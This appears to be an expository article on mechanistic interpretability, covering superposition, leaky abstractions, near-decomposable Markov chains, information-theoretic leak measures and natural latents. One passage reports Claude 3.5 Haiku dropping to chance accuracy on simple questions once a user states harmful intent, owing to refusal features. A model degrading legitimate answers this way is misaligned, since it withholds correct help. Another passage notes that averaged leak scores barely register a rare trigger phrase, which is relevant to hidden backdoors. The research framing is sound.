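# When lower-level details leak into the high-level features of neural networks

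## Neurons, features and levels of description

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer chose. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the program does well on a set of examples. The best-known networks today are language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print out every number in it, but a list of billions of numbers explains very little. Researchers who want to know how a network works therefore describe it in coarser terms. They might report that it has an internal signal for French text, a group of units that handles grammar, or a procedure for adding two numbers. This research is called interpretability, and the part that tries to explain the network's internal machinery is called mechanistic interpretability.

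Such descriptions are usable because they leave out nearly everything, and this does no harm as long as the omitted detail doesn't affect what the network does. When the detail does matter, someone who relies on the description will make wrong predictions, perhaps only on rare inputs, and perhaps without noticing.

### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations vary with the input.

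Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described each token as having a residual stream, which is the running sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream into another's. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which hold the neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

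The stream has few dimensions relative to the number of components that write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (a dimension here is one number in the list), and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have added to the stream for every dimension in it. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can still write to entirely separate regions of the stream and never interact, but nothing in the design makes them do so.

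### Features, and the dispute over neurons

A token's activations are a list of numbers, and a list of, say, 4,000 numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Most interpretability research assumes that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in this space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the arrow extends in that direction. When several features are present, their arrows add up, so with values x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Many concepts do seem to be directions, but the assumption doesn't always hold. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point to models that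 represent some concepts in other ways.

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. Using these directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the network computes x = Wf, where f lists the feature values and x holds the two numbers, and reconstructs the features as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b). When the features were always present, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all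 five in directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon, but one active feature then looked like faint activity in others.

Superposition would explain why so many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If features outnumber neurons, researchers have to look for directions instead of individual neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This small, separate network learns to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its first layer computes how active each entry is, and its second adds up the active ones. The network is trained to match the original vector closely while using few entries.

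In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred of them control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, and estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job.

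Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Judged this way, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

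### Deleting and swapping

A description in neurons still leaves detail out. One way to test whether that detail matters is ablation, which removes or overwrites part of a network's activity to see what changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, leaving one always-on block of neurons intact. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%, which is a small increase for removing so much. But this figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the damage was spread thinly over all the text or fell on a few hard passages.

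It also came from a single model. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. A full account of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even though it covers a smaller fraction of the network.

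An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value from the same place in a run on another input, whereas an ablation deletes the original value. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain direction encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Copying its value from a run on "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet" should switch the model's next word from "is" to "are" and change nothing else. If the verb stays singular, or if the model also starts writing about something other than cabinets, the researcher's description is wrong or incomplete.

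### Levels of description

The same bit of grammar can be described accurately at several levels. The lowest is hardware arithmetic, where a chip multiplies and adds numbers, rounding as it goes. A description in terms of weights gives the formulas without the rounding. One in terms of neurons lists the units that fire on "keys" and how strongly they fire. At the level of features, there is a direction for "plural subject", whichever neurons produce it. Above that are modules, which are groups of neurons that are closely connected internally or do one job, and that depend little on the rest of the network. One module might find the subject and another pick the verb form. The highest level is behaviour, where the description is that the model writes grammatical English.

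The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing brains at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies these levels to artificial networks and illustrates them with a cash register. At the top level, the register computes addition. At the middle level, its method might be to work in decimal, adding the last digits first and carrying. At the bottom level, its physical parts can be mechanical or silicon. A shopper checking a bill only needs to know that the machine adds, because either kind of machine gives the same total. Marr thought it best to start at the top, for much the same reason that people study bird flight through aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers.

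The cash register is an easy case, though, because its makers designed it so that the total would not depend on what the parts were made of. For systems that nobody designed that way, the hope that lower-level details can be ignored needs another basis, such as Herbert Simon's idea that complex systems tend to consist of weakly linked parts.

That hope matters more now that some of the field is moving to higher-level descriptions, which leave out more detail that might matter. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose networks fully into understandable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, and towards describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

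### Leaky abstractions

In programming, an abstraction is a simplification that lets people ignore something more complicated underneath. Programmers call it leaky when people have to deal with the complicated thing anyway. Joel Spolsky, who wrote the site Joel on Software, introduced the term in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). His law reads: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

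One of the essay's examples is SQL, a language for querying databases. The programmer states which records to fetch, and the database software works out the steps. A query for records where a=b and b=c returns the same records as one that also requires a=c, because the extra condition is redundant. But on some database servers, the longer query ran dramatically faster. A programmer who knew only SQL would have to study the query plan, the list of steps that SQL is meant to hide, to find out why.

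Whether SQL failed here depends on which outcome one cares about. The query screens off the procedure from the records, meaning that once one knows the query, knowing the procedure doesn't help predict which records come back. But the procedure matters a great deal for the running time.

The comparison with neural networks fails because nobody has specified the interfaces inside a trained network. SQL has written rules about what a query must return, so programmers can tell whether a surprise belongs to the interface or the implementation. Engineers design a network's layers, attention heads and residual stream, but training determines what goes into them, and Sharkey and colleagues concluded that these components are not the network's natural parts. They cite evidence that attention heads mix unrelated roles and that some representations span several layers. Their review predates most of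 the new work on neurons, which puts its conclusion about neurons in doubt.

A feature such as "plural subject" is something a researcher proposes after the network is trained. When the feature fails to predict the network's behavior, it is often hard to tell why. The network may really have the feature, but lower-level details that the feature leaves out also affect the behavior. Or the researcher may have defined the feature poorly, and a better definition would have predicted the behavior.

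### Three kinds of leak

"The detail leaks" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

In an *input leak*, some detail of the input changes the output even though the input still belongs to the same coarse category. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A photo of the same fish on a plate still shows a fish, but it lacks the fingers that the model partly relied on. This can happen even when the model's features are well defined. For example, the model could have a precise feature for "fish in a hand", which is not the category that people had in mind.

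An *internal leak* occurs when the feature values stay the same but something else in the activations changes what later layers compute. Researchers can test for this directly with a sparse autoencoder, by replacing an activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and then running the rest of the network. The reconstruction keeps the dictionary's feature values and discards whatever the dictionary missed, so if only the features mattered, the network's predictions would not change. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 in 2024, with a dictionary of 16 million entries, the loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. That is a big leak, although a better dictionary might have reduced it.

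The remaining kind is *crosstalk*, where activity in one module disturbs another. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added to each question a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Their preliminary explanation is that features that detect harm interact with a refusal feature, and together they pull certain attention heads away from the correct answer. Turning down the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model could apparently still work out the answers.

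A model that stops helping someone who announces a harmful plan may be doing roughly what its developers wanted. But the coarse description still fails to predict this behavior, since anyone who had studied only the part of the model that answers questions would have predicted a perfect score.

A leak occurs when a particular description fails on particular inputs, so a few examples cannot show how common leaks are. Do trained networks have high-level features that screen off lower-level details, meaning that the details make no further difference to the network's behavior once the features are known? If so, how often does this fail?

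## Near decomposability: weakly linked parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a general reason why people can often ignore lower-level details. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that most complex systems in nature and society have strong interactions within each part and weak interactions between parts. He called such systems nearly decomposable. For example, employees deal mostly with their own department, and forces within a molecule are stronger than forces between molecules.

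Simon's main illustration is a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles all start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly one temperature. Each room at first settles almost independently of the others. Over the longer run, the rooms affect each other only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens.

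Simon made a table of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than a small value ε. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already shown that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with a coarse system that has one variable per subsystem.

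Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the same result for Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If the states form weakly linked blocks, the chain's starting state within a block soon stops affecting where the chain is likely to be, while its starting block matters for much longer. Between those two times, the starting block screens off the starting state, meaning that once the block is known, the exact state adds almost nothing to a prediction of where the chain is.

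### A chain with four states

One example is a chain with two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. At each step, the chain leaves its current block with probability 0.03 from state 1, 0.01 from state 2, and 0.02 from either state 3 or state 4. After each step, it is equally likely to be in either state of the block it is then in.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
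| 2 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The obvious coarse model tracks only which block the chain is in and uses a 0.02 probability of leaving that block at each step. If the chain starts in state 1, this is wrong for the first step, because the true probability is 0.03. But after that step the chain is equally likely to be in either state of its block, so the average probability of leaving {1, 2} is 0.02, and the model is right from then on.

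The coarse model's early error still shrinks slowly. After two steps, the chain is in {3, 4} with probability 4.88%, while the coarse model predicts 3.92%. Each further step multiplies this gap by 0.96, so it halves about every 17 steps.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, separate these two sources of error. Let P be the full table of probabilities, Π the coarse table, and A the rule for spreading a block's probability over its states. If p₀ is the true starting distribution and π₀ the coarse one, then the error after k steps is at most

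‖π₀A − p₀‖ + k · ‖ΠA − AP‖.

The first term is the error in describing the start. The second compares taking a coarse step and then filling in the detail (ΠA) with filling in the detail and then taking a real step (AP). In the four-state chain both give the same result, so the second term is zero, and all of the error comes from treating a chain in state 1 as if it were equally likely to be in state 2.

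A coarse model can also make the second term zero without being useful. Michel and Siegle point out that, for any chain, the second term is zero for a model with only one state, which always predicts the chain's long-run average. Such a model is no help in predicting what happens next from a particular starting point.

### Lumpability

A chain is lumpable if all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving to any given other block. In symbols, for any states r and r′ in the same block, and any block σ, the sum of P(r, s) over the states s in σ must equal the sum of P(r′, s). The coarse model is then exact from every starting point. The four-state chain isn't lumpable, because states 1 and 2 have different probabilities of leaving their block, 0.03 and 0.01. It would be lumpable if both probabilities were 0.02.

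Lumpability doesn't require weak links. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, give an example with blocks {1, 3} and {2, 4}, in which the chain leaves the first block with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.7. The chain moves between blocks often, but its probability of leaving a block is exactly the same from either state in that block, so the current block is enough to determine the probabilities for the next one. Similarly, a neural network with many strong connections between its parts could still have an exact coarse description, as long as the omitted details made no difference to later layers.

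Dayar and Stewart expect only a small percentage of the chains that arise in practice to be lumpable. Weakly linked chains are *almost* lumpable, meaning they would be lumpable if some small probabilities were removed. One of their examples, an eight-state chain devised by the computer scientist P. J. Courtois, has three blocks, and no state leaves its block with a probability above 0.001. Two states in the first block move to the second block with probability 0.0009, and the remaining state does so with probability 0.0003. A coarse model of this chain makes tiny errors in absolute terms, but it can be wrong by a large factor about how often a rare event happens, which would matter if the second block represented a dangerous failure.

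The coarse model can also be inaccurate when the links between blocks are weak but the states within a block are poorly connected. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of Simon and Ando's approximation to the strength of the links between blocks and to properties of the blocks, including how close each one is to splitting into smaller blocks. Suppose states 1 and 2 of the four-state chain never exchange probability, so that a chain in state 1 stays there until it leaves the block. The links between blocks are as weak as before, but the starting state now affects the chance of leaving for as long as the chain stays in the block. A chain that starts in state 1 has a 78% chance of having left by step 50, while the coarse model predicts 64%.

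### Depth in place of time

A neural network's layers correspond only loosely to Simon's time steps. A 50-layer network has only 50 steps, each with different weights. Simon's thermometers work because heat keeps leaking through the same thin partitions until the cubicles reach the same temperature. A transformer has no such process. Whatever layer 3 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 40 unless another layer cancels it.

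If fine detail stops mattering in a transformer, it is usually because later layers don't respond to it. This is closer to lumpability than to a building reaching an even temperature. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its inputs add up to −1 or −7, so anything that depends only on its output is the same in both cases. Other neurons that receive the same inputs might still produce different outputs in the two cases.

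A network's layers can also enlarge existing errors, which the steps of Michel and Siegle's chain cannot do. Their bound relies on the probabilities of leaving a state and of staying in it adding up to 1, which keeps the total error to at most the sum of the errors made at each step. In a network, an error that grew by 10% at each of 50 layers would end up about 117 times as large, while one that shrank by 10% at each layer would end up at about 0.5% of its original size. Unless we know how the layers change errors, we can infer little about the error at the output from a small error in describing layer 5.

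Simon and Ando's theorem also concerns linear systems, in which separate influences add up. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later work, identifies non-linearity as a problem for near decomposability and notes that the 1962 paper doesn't discuss it. In a transformer, one component can determine whether another has any effect, for example by changing which tokens an attention head copies from.

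### Small weights with large effects

Small weights don't reliably identify a network's weakly linked parts, because a connection contributes its weight times an activation. A weight of 0.01 on an activation of 300 contributes 3, while a weight of 1 on an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.5. In a Markov chain, a link of 0.01 can never move more than 1% of the total probability because probabilities never exceed 1, but activations have no such limit.

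The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 100 and its outgoing weights are divided by 100, the network computes the same function. The neuron's outgoing links now look very weak, although its influence hasn't changed.

Small contributions can also add up. A neuron that receives 4,000 inputs of size 1, each through a weight of 0.01, gets a total of 40 if the contributions all have the same sign. For this reason, Dayar and Stewart measure coupling by adding up each state's links to other blocks and taking the largest total. Later layers can also magnify a small change. Attention heads exponentiate scores to get weights, so raising one token's score by 3 multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 20.

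Networks may still have weakly linked parts, but researchers have to measure the strength of a link by its effect on the network, and the result depends on the inputs they use. Two modules might barely interact on ordinary text because the activation that connects them is nearly always close to zero. An unusual prompt that raises this activation to 300 would create a strong link without changing any weights. Something like this may have happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, where a statement of harmful intent reduced its accuracy on simple questions to chance.

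### A channel that every layer shares

The residual stream is a more basic difficulty, because it gives every layer access to the output of every earlier layer. A transformer's architecture therefore doesn't divide it into weakly linked parts.

Simon considered two somewhat similar cases. Nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances, so the distance between parts becomes a poorer guide to whether they belong together. In an economy, most prices depend mainly on a few other prices, but consumption has strong links to nearly every industry. Simon treated consumption as a special case and kept the rest of the scheme.

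The same response works for a transformer only if most components use a small part of the stream. Components have to share the stream because 4,000 dimensions have room for only 31 separate regions of 128 dimensions each, while a model with 50 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,600 heads. They can share either by using the same dimensions for different purposes on different inputs or by using directions that overlap slightly.

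Slight overlaps are weak links in roughly Simon's sense. Two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1.6%, so a component detecting one feature also picks up about 1.6% of the other. If 100 other features are equally active and their effects have random signs, the total interference is typically about 16% of one feature's strength. With 1,000 active features it is about 50%. Training might arrange the directions better than chance, particularly for features that often occur together, but this would help less when an input combines features in unfamiliar ways.

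Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer uses it, so that the layer's input has a roughly constant overall size. A component that adds a very large vector therefore shrinks everything else in the next layer's input. This links all components, however well separated their directions are.

### Why training might produce weakly linked parts

The architecture doesn't separate a network into modules, so training would have to. Simon argues that complex systems end up with separable parts by telling a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and both often have to put down their work to answer the phone. When Tempus does so, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger group, and combines ten of the larger groups into a watch, so he loses only a little work when he is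 interrupted.

If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes a watch in only 44 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten groups. Hora has to complete 111 groups per watch, but loses about a twentieth as much work at each interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. By analogy, evolution should mostly produce systems made of stable parts, because other systems would take too long to evolve.

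Later researchers looked for conditions under which simulated evolution produces modules. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits toward a fixed goal and got tangled circuits. Modular circuits appeared when they switched every 20 generations between goals that combined the same sub-problems in different ways. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

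Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. The networks were small and took eight pixels as input, and their task was to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right half. The researchers selected networks only for accuracy in some runs, and for both accuracy and shorter connections in others. After 25,000 generations, the networks selected for both scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for the rest. The left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56% of the runs that favored shorter connections and in none of the others.

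The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed to reporting an object on *either* side, they typically needed 3 generations to solve it, and the others needed 65.

### Why gradient descent may not

Networks such as language models learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. Training has no equivalent of the phone calls that made Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart. A half-trained network stays intact between steps, so it doesn't need to be built from stable parts.

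Another of Simon's examples fits gradient descent better. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, takes about fifty billion billion attempts to open by trial and error. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes about 500. Somewhat like a click, the gradient provides information about every weight at every step, in tangled networks as well as modular ones. A network might still learn simple skills first and build on them, but that alone wouldn't keep the skills separate.

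Kashtan and Alon's circuits became modular because the goal kept changing, and Clune and colleagues found that this effect weakens when the changes come too slowly. Language seems to offer the kind of sub-problems that Kashtan and Alon used, since the same grammar is useful for recipes and court rulings. But language models usually learn from a shuffled mixture of texts, so the overall goal hardly changes from one step to the next.

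A task that splits neatly into parts isn't enough to produce a modular network either. Clune and colleagues found many tangled networks that performed perfectly on the pixel task, so selection for accuracy alone wouldn't eliminate them. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) show how common tangled solutions can be in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*. They evolved two matrices, A and B, whose product had to equal a target G. B is like the first layer of a network and A is like the second.

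Suppose a network multiplies its input by two matrices, A and B, and each output must copy one input and ignore the rest. Any invertible A works if B is its inverse. Some of these pairs give each input a separate pathway, but almost all of them mix the inputs together. When mutations *added* random numbers to the matrix entries, evolution produced accurate solutions that mixed the inputs. It produced solutions with separate pathways when mutations *multiplied* the entries by random numbers, because multiplication changes an entry near zero very little, so the entry tends to stay near zero.

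Friedlander and colleagues studied evolution, but gradient descent also works by adding corrections to weights. In their matrix model, if the starting weights were random and favoured no direction, gradient descent would be no more likely to reach the tidy solution than a rotated version of it, because rotating the hidden layer changes neither the error nor the course of training. Real networks are less symmetrical, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own directions special. In a network with several layers, the correction to a weight also depends on the other weights along the same pathway, so a pathway whose weights are all close to zero changes slowly, much as it does when mutations multiply the weights.

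Ordinary training methods also lack a close equivalent of Clune and colleagues' connection cost. The nearest common one is weight decay, which penalizes the square of each weight. Replacing one connection of weight 1 with two parallel connections of weight 0.5 halves this penalty, so weight decay can favour spreading a job over *more* connections.

Researchers can add a training penalty that favours modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that one such penalty produces modular connectivity. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks that learned to navigate by trial and reward developed separate modules for the two directions of movement as the penalty grew. When the penalty became too strong, the networks used only information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed.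 Gradient descent can evidently find modular networks, but these results came from training that rewarded modularity.

Simon also worried that people might overestimate how common such structure is, because complex systems without it might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". The same could be true of neural networks. Researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to isolate, but their tools might not distinguish a computation spread evenly over 10,000 neurons from noise. A collection of well-understood modules is therefore weak evidence about how modular the rest of the network is.

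## Screening off: when a coarse feature makes fine detail irrelevant

Suppose a language model has a feature for "plural subject" and is about to write either "is" or "are". If the feature screens off everything else, someone who knows only its value can predict the verb as well as someone who has read every activation in the network. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Information theory can measure how far a real case falls short of it by the effect of the finer detail on the outcome, rather than by the size of any weight.

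### Measuring a leak in bits

The measure needs three variables. Y is the outcome, such as the choice between "is" and "are". C is the coarse variable, here the value of the feature. D is the fine detail, which could be one neuron's activation or everything in the network that C leaves out. C screens off D from Y if

P(Y | C, D) = P(Y | C)

for every combination of C and D that occurs. The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of an outcome for someone who knows both C and D, and the right side is its probability for someone who knows only C.

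When the two sides differ, the size of the leak is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; D | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, D).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know the variables after the bar. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The leak is therefore how much knowing D reduces the uncertainty that remains once we know C. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when C screens off D.

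Holding the coarse feature C fixed can change how much information the detail D gives about the output Y. A neuron that responds to the word "keys" will correlate with the verb "are", because both go with plural subjects, but it may add no information about the verb once we know that the subject is plural. Holding C fixed can also make D informative. If C and D are independent fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match, D alone gives no information about Y, but D determines Y once C is known, so the leak is one bit.

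The choice of outcome matters here, as it did with the SQL query. Apart from rounding effects, all the activations at one layer of a language model determine the probabilities it gives to the next word. If Y is the most probable word and D is everything about those activations that C leaves out, then H(Y | C, D) is zero and the leak equals H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. A "plural subject" feature might leave almost no uncertainty about "is" versus "are" but a great deal about which noun comes next.

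### The same mechanism with different inputs

For example, let C and D be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y equals C when D = 0, but differs from C with probability 0.1 when D = 1. Someone who knows only C and predicts that Y equals C will be wrong 5% of the time, which leaves h(0.05) = 0.286 bits of uncertainty about Y. Someone who also knows D has no uncertainty when D = 0 and h(0.1) = 0.469 bits when D = 1, or 0.234 bits on average. The leak is the difference, about 0.052 bits.

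Now suppose D is always 1. The coarse prediction is then wrong 10% of the time, twice as often as before, but the measured leak falls to zero because learning D can't help predict Y if D never varies.

| Share of inputs with D = 1 | Errors from predicting Y = C | Leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.052 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.014 |
| 100% | 10% | 0 |

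The rule that turns C and D into Y is the same in every row. A leak score therefore depends on both the network and the distribution of inputs, and a score from one distribution may be badly wrong for another. A researcher who tested this system only on inputs with D = 0, and then only on inputs with D = 1, would measure no leak either time, even though the error rate rose from 0% to 10%.

The score is also an average, so rare failures hardly affect it. If a trigger phrase appears in one input in a million and always reverses the answer, the leak is about 0.00002 bits, about 2,400 times smaller than in the two-bit example.

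A different problem arises when D equals C in all the available data. Y could then depend entirely on D and the leak would still be zero, because knowing C is enough to work out D. To tell which variable Y depends on, a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed, as an interchange intervention does.

### Natural latents

In these examples somebody supplied the coarse variable. A harder problem is to say which coarse variables are worth looking for in the first place. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose a criterion based on screening off. A latent is a variable that appears in someone's model of the world but that they don't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

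- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. In the notation above, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, so Λ screens off each part from the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero.

Grammatical number comes close to meeting the screening-off and redundancy conditions. In "The keys to the cabinet are", either "keys" or "are" is enough to show that the subject is plural. Once a reader knows the subject is plural, the noun gives no further help in choosing between "is" and "are". A noun like "sheep" breaks the redundancy condition because it doesn't show whether there is one sheep or several.

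Each condition is easy to meet without the other. X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, since someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. A constant latent is trivially redundant. To meet both conditions, Λ has to contain everything the two parts share and nothing else. Often no such variable exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computable from either part makes the two parts independent.

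### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when two minds with different concepts can understand each other. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, and therefore natural, Bob's latent must determine hers.

The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and get the same answer. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so her two answers are also independent given it. Two answers that always agree can be independent only if neither is uncertain, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

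The converse holds too. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because both satisfy mediation. If Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, no matter which latent he chooses, it has to be a function of both X₁ and X₂ separately, which is the redundancy condition. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, but the theorem still gives a bound. If Bob's latent misses mediation by ε_med bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε_red bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, takes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails was more common), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves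 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median on average, which is ε_red. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and roughly similar predictions may not be enough. Suppose X₁ is a random million-bit message sent down a line and X₂ is what arrives. Alice is almost certain that the line works, and Bob is almost certain that it delivers noise. Each gives the other possibility a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰. For Alice, the message is an almost perfect natural latent. For Bob, what was sent and what arrived are almost unrelated, so a latent that contains no information is enough. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two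 sets of predictions are, is the average penalty in bits for predicting with one set when the other is correct. Here it is at most 50 bits, yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Two neural networks trained on the same data also make similar but not identical predictions, so the theorem alone can't guarantee that one network's features translate into the other's.

The mathematics is still changing. Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft had a weaker redundancy condition, which required only that ignoring any single observable lose no information about the latent. Its guarantee was also weaker, because Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's plus random noise. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes unfinished work by Harwood and Jeremy Gillen on whether a noisy latent of this kind always implies a noise-free one that is almost as good.

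### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These theorems are part of a larger programme based on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the world has fairly compact summaries that are useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems would converge on them. If this is right, we should expect to find many human concepts inside a trained network.

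Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect trained systems to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system that has to predict one part from the other through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that is recoverable from either part, so a system that has to work with missing inputs will tend to represent it too. Both seem to me plausible reasons why training might favour natural latents, but neither proves that gradient descent finds them.

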